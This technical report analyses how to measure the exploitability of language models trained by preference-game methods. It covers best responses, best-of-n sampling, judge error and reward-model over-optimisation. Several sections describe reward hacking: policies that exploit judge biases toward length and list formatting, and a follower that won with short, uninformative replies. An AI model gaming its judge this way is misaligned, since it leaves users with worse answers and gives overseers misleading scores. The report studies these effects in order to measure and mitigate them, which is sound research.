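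Munos and colleagues' tournament among 14 policies is more informative. The table shows the results for four of them, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Each win rate has a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Policy | Win rate against the reference policy | Highest win rate of any opponent | Duality gap at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward-model training | 99.0% | 59.8% | 0.20 |
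| Self-play | 98.3% | 59.2% | 0.18 |
| Nash-MD, one-eighth reference policy in the mixture | 98.2% | 47.0% | No positive bound |
| Trained only against the reference policy | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.70 |

The first three policies do almost equally well against the reference policy, so their win rates against it could not have distinguished them. The last one beats the reference policy 94.3% of the time but loses badly to other opponents. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the preference model and to the one policy it trained against.

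The missing bound for Nash-MD is encouraging, but none of its 13 opponents was trained to beat it. Close matches between the top poker programs also hid large weaknesses.

The last row also shows that training against a fixed policy may fail to find a best response to it. On the penalised payoff, with the preference model used in training, the policy trained only against the reference policy scored 0.933 against it. Self-play scored 0.981 and the best Nash-MD policy 0.986, although neither had trained only against the reference policy. A tester who treated the first policy as the best response would have put the reference policy's penalised gap at 0.87, when it is at least 0.97.

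The choice of payoff also changes the bounds. On the penalised payoff with the training preference model, the best Nash-MD policy scored 0.769 against the policy from standard reward-model training, so that policy's penalised gap is at least 0.54. With PaLM 2 Large and no penalty, the same opponent gives a bound of only 0.20. (The comparison changes both the judge and the penalty, so it can't separate their effects.)

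Liu and colleagues' results show that ranking methods by their win rates against a fixed opponent can reverse the order found in direct comparisons. On Llama-3-8B, COMAL beat every other method directly, including INPO 64% of the time. Against the starting model, however, COMAL won 90.4% of comparisons and INPO won 92.9%.

Benchmark differences between methods also vary from paper to paper. INPO beat SPPO by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and by 0.1 in Wu and colleagues', but the two groups used different starting models, training signals and judges. Scores also don't track theoretical guarantees. Wu and colleagues' highest AlpacaEval 2 score for MNPO, 59.6%, came from a version in which the players have different judges, which removes the method's convergence guarantee.

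### Why the theorems do not bound a trained model's gap

Most of the theorems assume that the update in each round is exact. Nash-MD, for example, adjusts the probability of every answer separately. A language model uses the same weights to compute the probability of every answer, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

Munos and colleagues therefore used a simplified version of Nash-MD, Nash-MD-PG, which takes a single gradient step per round instead of solving for the new policy. It also builds the mixture one token at a time, because rescaling the probabilities of all possible answers would take too much computation. This produces a somewhat different mixture, and they leave analyzing the difference to future work.

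Such shortcuts can greatly change the results, even though the theorem for Nash-MD stays the same. In Zhou and colleagues' game with ten answers, Nash-MD-PG converged only when the penalty was large. They also trained language models with a version of Nash-MD that follows the exact update more closely. This version beat the reference policy up to 72.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% for Nash-MD-PG, and won about 70% of direct comparisons against Nash-MD-PG.

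EGPO's theorem allows for random errors in the estimated win rates, but its bound on the penalised gap grows quickly with them. Suppose there are ten answers, β is 0.1, and the learning rate is the largest that the theorem permits. If each estimated win rate has a standard error of only 0.001, the bound never falls below about 0.28. Estimating the win rate of one evenly matched answer that precisely takes 250,000 comparisons. (The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound.)

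The number of possible answers is an even bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with N answers and a uniform reference policy,

original gap ≤ penalised gap + 2β ln N.

Their language model wrote answers of up to 64 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would allow 10^320 answers of that length. With their β of 0.1, the last term would be about 147. A much smaller β would fix this, but the theorem also requires a learning rate below 1/(2N), so it would need more than 10^320 rounds. The theorem is informative for a game with ten answers but not for a language model.

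The experiments also stop after very few rounds. Zhang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Nan and colleagues each trained for three. INPO's bound for the average policy falls as 1/√T over T rounds, so three rounds reduce it by a factor of only 1.7 compared with one. COMAL's guarantee applies after unlimited changes of the reference policy, but its experiments had three stages of six rounds each. More rounds may not help. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B using INPO with a small penalty, the model's win rate dropped sharply in the seventh round, so they reported its best earlier version.

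Another common assumption is coverage, meaning that training includes enough of the answers that could matter. INPO learns only from answers its current policy gives. If a strong reply is extremely unlikely under that policy, training may never sample it, and the model will then not learn to compete with it. A best responder could still use that reply because it is not limited to answers sampled from the policy.

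Nan and colleagues construct a game in which this happens. With probability at least 1 − δ, INPO's penalised gap stays above a fixed constant for T rounds of n samples each, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β)).

Their experiments used a β of 0.0025 for the standard version of INPO. With that β and a δ of 0.05, INPO could draw about 3 × 10^41 samples in the constructed game without closing the gap. This is a worst case, and INPO still improved Llama-3-8B on every benchmark they used. But improving on benchmarks does not show that training has covered the replies a best responder would use.

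ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β by searching for poorly covered answers. Its theorem assumes a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly all the exact updates, and the algorithm it analyzes uses on the order of t³ comparisons in round t. The version for language models approximates the search to save compute and takes only a few gradient steps per round.

COMAL's theorem assumes that the original game has an equilibrium that gives some probability to every answer the starting model can produce. At such an equilibrium, each of these answers must win exactly half its comparisons with the equilibrium policy, as A, B and C do in the worked example. Language models typically give at least a tiny probability to any string of tokens, so even nonsense would have to win half its comparisons, which is implausible for most prompts.

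Finally, all the theorems take the judge's preferences as the true payoffs. The preference model in Munos and colleagues' experiments agreed with human ratings on about 78% of test comparisons, so even a policy with no gap under that model could lose to another policy when people judge.

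## How a best response to a language model could be computed

None of the six papers in the previous section reports results for an opponent trained to beat the finished model. In some ways, such an opponent would be easier to build than the ones in poker and Go. Finding the best response to a fixed language model is ordinary reward maximisation, which developers already do when they train a model against a reward model. The main difficulty is the number of possible answers.

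### From a game to a reward

If π is the frozen policy, every answer y to a prompt x has a fixed score,

r(x, y) = P(y ≻ π | x),

which is the probability that the judge prefers y to an answer drawn from π. An opponent's win rate is the average score of its answers, so the best response gives the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) takes the same step in the board game Diplomacy by fixing the policies of all players but one.

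A best response can be computed even when preferences are cyclic, because answers can be ranked by their scores against a fixed policy. In the game with answers A, B and C, their respective scores against a policy that always answers A are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, so C ranks highest. This ranking applies only against that policy. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the best response to a policy that always answers C is B, even though A beats every other answer.

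To estimate a score, a tester draws answers from π, has the judge compare y with each one, and averages the results. With 100 yes-or-no judgements, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. This method needs only samples from π, so it works for closed models too. Local best response in poker also needed the program's action probabilities.

In a preference game, each player makes a single move, and there are no hidden cards. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, but the other player doesn't reply in between, so the exploiter has no replies to predict. Payoffs are also graded, so an answer that wins 60% of comparisons scores higher than one that wins 50%, whereas a game of Go ends in only a win or a loss.

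On the other hand, even the possible 64-token answers vastly outnumber the decision points in Go. Poker also has rules that fix the payoff of every hand, but no such rules connect the scores of different answers, so an untested answer could always score higher than all the tested ones.

### Searching a fixed list of answers

A tester can search for a best response by checking a fixed list, by sampling, or by training with a penalty. Each method produces a real opponent, so that opponent's true win rate gives a lower bound on the duality gap. The comparison of these methods and the worked example are derived in this report, except where a source is named.

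The tester can collect a fixed list of candidate answers to each prompt, score them all and pick the highest-scoring one. The candidates can come from rival models, people or earlier attacks. If the scores are exact, this gives the exact best response among opponents limited to the list. Adding candidates can raise the lower bound on exploitability but never reduce it.

An opponent can be much stronger if it chooses separately for each prompt. Model M in the earlier example beat each of two rivals 60% of the time but lost 80% of comparisons to a policy that combined their answers. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) measures exploitability over a finite set of agents by letting the opponent choose any of them in each context, even when the evaluated policy is penalized for cost.

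### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the tester draws n answers from a language model, often the reference policy, and submits the one with the highest score. If a fraction p of the model's answers are strong, the sample contains at least one strong answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of this, n must be about 3/p.

A failed search puts an upper limit on p but not on the gap. If none of 300 sampled answers beats π more than 60% of the time, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the model's answers do. But a best responder could give one of those rare answers every time, so the gap could still be large.

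*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses a similar method to build exploiters for Diplomacy. The exploiters respond to a small number of moves sampled from the target policy, and the paper reports their results as lower bounds on exploitability.

Sampling more answers moves the opponent away from the original model only slowly. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, give an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two when a single score ranks the answers:

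ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 64, the formula gives about 3.2. Ye and colleagues also measured an average divergence of 456 between two Google models, Gemma-7B and Gemma-2B. Best-of-n would need more than 10^198 samples to reach that divergence. A list that includes answers from other models can therefore reveal weaknesses that sampling from one model would almost never find.

### The penalised best response

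The penalised best response from the first section gives answer y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

The win rate of the best response in the penalised game, measured without the penalty, is a lower bound on the gap in the original game. Its penalised payoff plus π's own penalty is the exact gap in the penalised game.

Developers can approximate this policy with standard reinforcement learning or with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that this policy is IPO's unique solution when both answers in each pair come from the opponent. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) A tester could therefore draw pairs of answers from π, ask the judge to choose between them, and run IPO on its choices.

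The proof assumes that π gives every answer a nonzero probability and that the preference probabilities are known. In practice, training on samples from π would have the coverage problem described in the previous section.

### A worked example

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers beat π 90% of the time, the other 99% beat it 50% of the time, and no other answer does better. With noiseless scores, the methods give these results:

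| Opponent | Share of strong answers | Win rate against π | Lower bound on the duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 50.4% | 0.01 |
| Best-of-16 | 14.9% | 55.9% | 0.12 |
| Best-of-64 | 47.4% | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Best-of-256 | 92.4% | 86.9% | 0.74 |
| Penalised, β = 0.2 | 6.9% | 52.8% | 0.06 |
| Penalised, β = 0.1 | 35.5% | 64.2% | 0.28 |
| Penalised, β = 0.05 | 96.8% | 88.7% | 0.77 |
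| Full best response | 100% | 90% | 0.80 (exact) |

Best-of-64 finds a strong answer with probability 1 − 0.99^64 = 0.474, so it wins 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.474 = 69.0% of comparisons.

For the penalised response at β = 0.1, the strong answers have a total weight of 0.01 × e^9 and the other answers have 0.99 × e^5. Dividing both by e^5 gives 0.546 and 0.99, so the strong answers get 0.546/1.536 = 35.5% of the probability. The win rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.355 = 64.2%.

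This opponent does not always give strong answers because of the penalty. Always giving them would win 90% of comparisons but incur a penalty of at least 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46, leaving a payoff of at most 0.44, compared with 0.54 for the penalised response.

A tester who used only a penalised opponent with β = 0.2 would find a gap of at least 0.06, although the true gap is 0.80.

### Why winning answers need fresh judgements

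Real scores are noisy, and choosing the highest one favours lucky candidates. Suppose π is unbeatable and each of 64 candidates has a true win rate of exactly 50% against it. If the tester scores each candidate with 20 yes-or-no judgements, the highest score will average about 76%. The tester would then estimate a gap of 0.51 when the true gap is zero.

Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this selection bias, because the tester picks a lucky answer on every prompt.

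The solution is to choose the answers first, then compare them with new samples from π using new judgements. One new comparison on each of 1,000 prompts gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the answers in this example takes 1.28 million judgements, so the check increases the number of judgements by less than 0.1%.

Noise also weakens the attack itself. Suppose the tester in the worked example draws 64 answers and compares each with π only once. About 32 will win, and the tester has to choose among them at random. The chosen answer has a perfect record, but the probability that it is a strong one is only

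(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8%.

Its true win rate averages 50.7%, compared with 69.0% under noiseless scoring.

Collecting new judgements from the same judge corrects for luck but not for errors that the judge repeats. Hosseini and colleagues used one preference model to choose among sampled answers and a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to evaluate the result. On a summarisation task, an equilibrium mixture of 64 sampled answers won 73.5% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries, while a single sample won 62.9%, so the improvement held under a different judge.

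### When regret gives an upper bound

In some cases, a theorem about the exploiter's regret can provide an upper bound on the duality gap. Suppose an exploiter trains against a frozen π and wins a fraction w of comparisons, averaged over all rounds of training. Its average regret R is how much more the best response would have won, so

best possible win rate = w + R.

If w is 55% and a theorem guarantees that R is at most 0.03, no opponent can win more than 58%, so the duality gap is at most 0.16.

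Regret can also bound the duality gap of a policy trained by self-play. Each version wins half its comparisons with itself, so the best opponent of the average policy wins exactly 1/2 + R of its comparisons, where R is the average regret. The average policy's exploitability is therefore R. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses a similar argument to bound the duality gap of a mixture of all the policies from training, but not that of the final policy.

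The number of rounds is not necessarily the obstacle. A standard algorithm multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η × score) in every round and then rescales. With the best step size η, its average regret after T rounds is at most

√(ln(1/p) / (2T)),

where p is the starting probability of the best answer. Even if p is 10^−100, about 46,000 rounds guarantee a regret of at most 0.05. But the guarantee assumes exact updates, which language model training does not make. If a real exploiter stops improving, the tester knows its win rate but not its regret.

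Hosseini and colleagues prove a different kind of upper bound. They sample N answers from a reference policy and compute the equilibrium of the game among those answers. If N is at least 4C ln(2/ε), the equilibrium's gap in the full game is at most 3εC. Here ε is the judge's typical error on the reference policy's answers, and C, which measures coverage, is one divided by the probability of the rarest answer.

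With ten equally likely answers and an error of 0.01, 212 samples guarantee a gap of at most 0.3. The bound is useless if the rarest answer has a probability of 10^−20. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which any method using the same imperfect judge has a gap of at least εC/(2√2), so a better algorithm could improve the general guarantee only by a constant factor.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example in which one of four answers, d, never appears in the data. The other three, a, b and c, tie with one another, and two preference models disagree only about d. In one model, d always beats b, always loses to c and ties with a. In the other, d always beats a and c and ties with b. Comparisons among a, b and c cannot show which model is correct, and every policy has a gap of at least 0.25 under one of them.

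### Stackelberg learning

A best response knows π's probabilities but not which answer π will give. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, train against a stronger opponent. A leader answers the prompt, then a follower reads that answer and tries to write a better one. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which one player commits before the other moves. (Other methods also use the name. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes one in which the language model leads and the reward model follows.)

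The follower can choose a different reply to each answer, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. In the A, B and C game, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B:

| Policy | Best response wins | Best follower wins |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% |
| Uniform mixture | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Equilibrium (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 50% | 66% |

The leader should therefore always answer A, although this policy is exploitable in the ordinary preference game. A follower's win rate is not a lower bound on the duality gap, since the best follower wins 66% of the time against a policy whose gap is zero. The best possible follower's win rate would give an upper bound, because that follower does at least as well as a best response. A trained follower may do worse than the best possible one, so its win rate gives neither bound.

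In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to play both roles. The judge combined five separately trained models that scored qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. They compared the result with Nash-MD-PG and with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that maximises a reward. The follower had either improved an answer from its own leader or seen the target's actual answer:

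| Target | Follower wins without seeing the target's answer | Follower wins after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, original | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| RLOO | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 59.4% | 60.0% |

The middle column gives valid lower bounds on the duality gap, because the follower is an ordinary opponent in that setting. The bounds are 0.60 for the original model, 0.31 for RLOO and 0.19 for Nash-MD-PG. Seeing the target's answer raised the follower's win rate by less than one percentage point, so the follower seems to win mainly by writing answers that the judge generally prefers, rather than by countering a particular answer. The follower also beat its own leader's answers 60.5% of the time after reading them.

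The advantage over Nash-MD-PG disappeared in larger models. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports in its appendices that the follower won 51.1% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG when both started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.3% when both started from one with 3 billion. In one setting with the smaller model, the follower won 85% of comparisons with the original model by giving short, uninformative replies that asked for more details.

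Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model. On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for answer length, the starting model scored 8.8%, the leader 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the follower scored 61.9%, below the starting model's 67.5%.

### Exploiters trained against language models

Researchers have trained language models to beat a fixed starting model. For example, Munos and colleagues trained one model, described in the previous section, only against the reference policy, but it did worse against that policy than models trained by other methods.

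Ye and colleagues used IPO in a similar way. Their target was Zephyr-SFT-7B, a model that had not yet trained on preferences. They sampled two of its answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, used a preference model to choose between them, and trained a copy of the target on the results. The same preference model then judged the trained model on 3,000 new prompts:

| Strength of the KL penalty | Win rate against the frozen target | Lower bound on the duality gap |
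|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.9% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 79.5% | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 71.0% | 0.42 |

As in the worked example, a weaker penalty produced a stronger opponent. The trained models are not exact penalised best responses, because Ye and colleagues had to average log-probabilities over the length of each answer to make IPO converge.

The strongest of these models was itself exploitable. It lost 78% of comparisons to a model that Ye and colleagues trained over three rounds with newly collected answers, so its gap is at least 0.56. They had not trained that opponent specifically to beat it.

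No published study appears to freeze a language model after preference training, train a new exploiter against it, and report the resulting bound. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together, so the attacker's target keeps changing.

Game research offers more direct precedents for such a study. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new exploiter against the frozen policy at each checkpoint, while *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate exploiter for each seat in the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the 2020 Diplomacy study, the exploiter started as a copy of its target and scored at least 42%, compared with about 14% for an equal share among the seven players.

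An exploiter for a language model would also need to start from a trained model, since an untrained network could not write a sentence. A copy of the target already writes well, but it may rarely produce answers that would beat the target's. A tester could therefore train several exploiters from different starting models, with weak and strong penalties, and use best-of-n to choose among their answers. The tester would then compare the best answer to each new prompt with fresh samples from the target.

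The tester should also check how much of a known gap this procedure can find. One way is to restrict both players to 1,000 fixed answers per prompt, calculate the exact best response, and see how close the trained exploiters come. The poker attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained did far better against simple programs than against Slumbot, so the check should use a strong language model whose weaknesses are hard to find.

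## When the payoff itself is learned

The rules of poker and Go determine who wins, but nobody knows the exact payoffs of a preference game. Developers estimate them with a learned preference model or use a language model as the judge. An exploiter trained against such a judge shows how badly a policy can lose according to that judge, but people might disagree with the judge about who won.

### Learned gap, human gap and judge error

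Let P*(π′ ≻ π) be the true probability that people prefer an answer from π′ to one from π, and let P̂(π′ ≻ π) be the judge's estimate. Each gives its own duality gap:

learned gap(π) = 2 · max P̂(π′ ≻ π) − 1,

human gap(π) = 2 · max P*(π′ ≻ π) − 1.

The third quantity is the judge's error, ε, which is the largest difference between P̂(π′ ≻ π) and P*(π′ ≻ π) across all opponents π′ considered.

A small error keeps the two gaps close together. Let b be the best response according to the judge. Then

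max P̂(π′ ≻ π) = P̂(b ≻ π) ≤ P*(b ≻ π) + ε ≤ max P*(π′ ≻ π) + ε.

The first inequality holds because the judge is wrong about b by at most ε. The second holds because b can't do better with people than the opponent that does best with people. Swapping P̂ and P* gives the same limit in the other direction, so the two maxima differ by at most ε. Each gap doubles its maximum, and therefore

|learned gap(π) − human gap(π)| ≤ 2ε.

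The answers A, B and C from the first section show that this bound can be reached. People prefer C to A 60% of the time, so a policy that always answers A has a human gap of 0.2. If the judge estimates 55% and its other estimates are correct, ε is 0.05 and the learned gap is 0.1, which differs from the human gap by exactly 2ε.

Researchers who estimate the payoffs of games from simulations use a similar result. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) states that at an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating in the true game. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) extends the limit to 2ε + γ when each player could still gain up to γ in the estimated game. One ε allows for error in the payoff from deviating, and the other for error in the current payoff. In a preference game, the current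 payoff has no error because a policy wins exactly half its comparisons with itself under any judge. The amount each player can gain therefore differs by at most ε between the estimated and true games.

Even when the two gaps are similar, the weaknesses behind them can be different. Suppose three answers have these win rates against π:

| Answer | According to the judge | According to people |
|---|---|---|
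| D | 90% | 40% |
| E | 45% | 80% |
| F | 60% | 60% |

The learned gap is 0.8 and the human gap is 0.6. But an exploiter trained against the judge will always answer D, and people prefer π's answers to D. Asking people to compare D with π's answers would expose this false alarm, but it wouldn't reveal E, the real weakness, because training against the judge leads the exploiter to D instead. To find answers like E, a tester needs candidates chosen without the judge, such as answers that people picked over π's in ordinary use.

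### Why a best response finds the judge's errors

The judge's score for an answer is the true win rate plus an error, and a best response maximises the sum. It therefore favours answers that the judge overrates, and fresh judgements from the same judge won't correct this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The share of an apparent gain that is real, on average, is

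Var(true scores) / (Var(true scores) + Var(errors)).

If true win rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the judge's errors have one of 5, true differences account for 100/125, or 80%, of the variance in the judge's estimates. An answer that seems 30 points better than average is therefore about 24 points better. A harder search always finds better answers here, although the judge's estimates overstate the improvement.

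Real judges can do worse because they make larger errors on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were usually better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. An exploiter will then write answers longer than any in that data.

A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to ε. Hosseini and colleagues relate the two through coverage. They define the coverage C(π) of a policy as the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over its own answers. If the judge's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the reference policy is s, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its error on π′ against π to

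s · √(C(π′) · C(π)).

Suppose a judge has s = 0.01 and π is the reference policy itself, which has a coverage of 1. An exploiter that always gives an answer with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 has a coverage of 10,000. The limit is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which rules nothing out. A judge that is very accurate on ordinary answers could be almost entirely wrong about this one.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

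Developers met this problem with reward models before they trained language models on preference games. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

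The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

α reflects the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and the gold score returns to its starting value at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

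Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. A larger language model started with a higher gold score but peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, because it kept the model closer to that point without improving the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that the gold model may have more in common with its proxies than people do, so over-optimisation could begin sooner with real judges.

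Later work found similar curves in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that such methods can over-optimise before completing one pass through their training data.

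Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much data a proxy needs. In their theoretical model, the largest true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Raising K far beyond ln M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. When data are the limit, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raise the achievable gain by only about 40%.

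Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results barely distinguish the two. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. They have not tested the rule on human preferences.

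These curves matter for measuring exploitability because a full best response can be arbitrarily far from the reference policy. As a tester trains stronger exploiters, their win rates should rise according to the judge, but may peak and then fall according to human raters. The raters should therefore evaluate the whole series, including the weaker exploiters. Any exploiter that beats π according to the raters gives a lower bound on the human gap.

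### Training against a pessimistic judge

A developer can allow for the judge's errors by training against the least favourable judge that still fits the data. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the general principle as behaving as if the world were plausibly worse than the data suggest. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to preference games.

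One approach starts with the set of preference models that fit the human comparisons nearly as well as the best one. The policy then maximises its win rate while an adversary chooses the opponent and picks a preference model from this set. Ye and colleagues studied this approach in theory, but Gupta and colleagues show that it can fail badly when some answers are missing from the data.

Suppose people always prefer answer 1 to answer 2 and have never compared either with answer 3. A policy that always gives answer 1 could lose every comparison, because the adversary can choose answer 3 and a model in which it always wins. If the policy gives answer 1 with probability q and answer 3 otherwise, the adversary has two good replies:

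| Adversary's answer | Adversary's assumption | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 always beats 1 | (1 − q)/2 |
| 1 | 1 always beats 3 | q/2 |

Setting q to 1/2 maximizes the worst-case win rate, at 25%. Half the time, the pessimistic policy therefore gives an answer that nobody has ever evaluated. Pessimism about a reward model doesn't have this problem, because unfamiliar answers get low scores and the policy avoids them.

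Gupta and colleagues' solution is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover well. In the example, the opponent can then give only answers 1 and 2, so the best policy always gives answer 1. They prove that, with the KL penalty left aside, the resulting policy's true win rate against any covered opponent is at least

1/2 − 2√(Cδ),

where C measures how far covered policies may depart from the data and δ is how much the plausible preference models disagree, on average, about answers like those in the data. The bound weakens quickly. If δ is 0.01, it guarantees a win rate of 30% when C is 1 but only 10% when C is 4. It gives no protection against opponents outside the covered set, where a best response may well be.

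The practical algorithm, P3O, starts with the best-fitting preference model and repeats three steps:

1. Adjust the policy to win more often against a running average of its earlier versions.
2. Adjust the preference model to make the policy win less often, with a penalty for changing its predictions on familiar answers.
3. Update the running average.

A variant called PRPO uses a reward model instead of a general preference model. Both approximate the original problem in ways the proof does not cover.

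Gupta and colleagues tested the methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter policy, and on helpful dialogue, with an 8-billion-parameter one. They compared the methods with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method; DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers; and Nash-EMA, Munos and colleagues' method, which trains against a running average of the policy. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in training, judged the results.

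All the methods kept improving when scored by the models used in training, and REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods. P3O and PRPO ranked higher on summaries when Gemini was the judge, and their scores did not decline with further training. With a weak KL penalty, REINFORCE won nearly every comparison with the reference policy according to its own reward model, while its win rate according to Gemini kept falling.

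The trained models' answers suggest that the training judges overrated length and list formatting. In the dialogue task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers about 40% to 50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its answers as lists. In one example, a user thanks the assistant for information about a lake. P3O replies that the user is welcome, while Nash-EMA gives more facts about the Caspian Sea.

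Even so, Gemini preferred Nash-EMA to both pessimistic methods on dialogue when asked only which answer was more helpful. When Gupta and colleagues asked it to favour answers that were helpful but not too wordy, it strongly preferred the pessimistic methods. For summaries, they had also told Gemini to prefer very short ones, which probably favoured P3O and PRPO. The experiments are good evidence that pessimism reduces padding, but without human judges they can't show how much it reduces the human gap.

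Pessimism may also be more precise than a KL penalty, which penalizes departures from the reference policy regardless of how uncertain the judge's scores are. P3O and PRPO used almost no KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also found a high-quality policy far from the reference policy after removing the penalty.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a different set of plausible judges. It starts from the estimated win rates and lets an adversary change them, with a fixed limit on the total change as measured by KL divergence. Turning a 53% majority into an even split requires a divergence of about 0.0018, while doing the same to an 80% majority requires about 0.22, roughly 120 times as much. The method therefore discourages reliance on narrow majorities that could be noise or could change after release.

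If the budget is large enough to include people's true preferences, the worst-case win rate in this game is a guaranteed minimum against every opponent. Computing it exactly can be infeasible, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier problem that gives a lower bound. Language model judges preferred the resulting model to one trained with Nash-MD in five of six summarisation settings. The researchers say these experiments illustrate the method but do not verify the guarantee.

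### Biases of language model judges

Language models that act as judges can favour an answer because it comes first, because it is longer, or because a related model wrote it. These biases are well known, and *PromptOps* (2026) warns that choosing a more capable judge doesn't remove them. Automatic judges have also given high scores to answers with almost no useful content.

Researchers usually report how often a judge agrees with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result of more than 80% agreement for strong judges on general chat. It also describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Repeatability is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with a judge's scores.

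An agreement rate is also hard to convert into ε because people disagree with one another. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. *PromptOps* recommends comparing a judge's agreement rate with the rate at which people agree with one another.

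Judges with similar agreement rates can have different biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three judges had a bias about answer length that a fourth, Skywork, lacked, and it warns that overall accuracy can hide such differences. An exploiter trained against one of those three could win by changing the length of its answers. The other two might confirm the result because they share the bias, so a second judge is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

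*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as overconfidence or underconfidence about an identifiable group of answers, such as those from the judge's own model family. It corrects the judge's probabilities after training, which reduced these errors on several human preference datasets. This can lower ε for answers in those groups, but an exploiter may find answers outside them.

Some biases are hard to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Human labels may also be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose between answers without having a real opinion, in which case a judge's agreement with them means little. The size of the human gap would then depend on how the researchers worded the question.

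### How far the poker and Go comparisons hold

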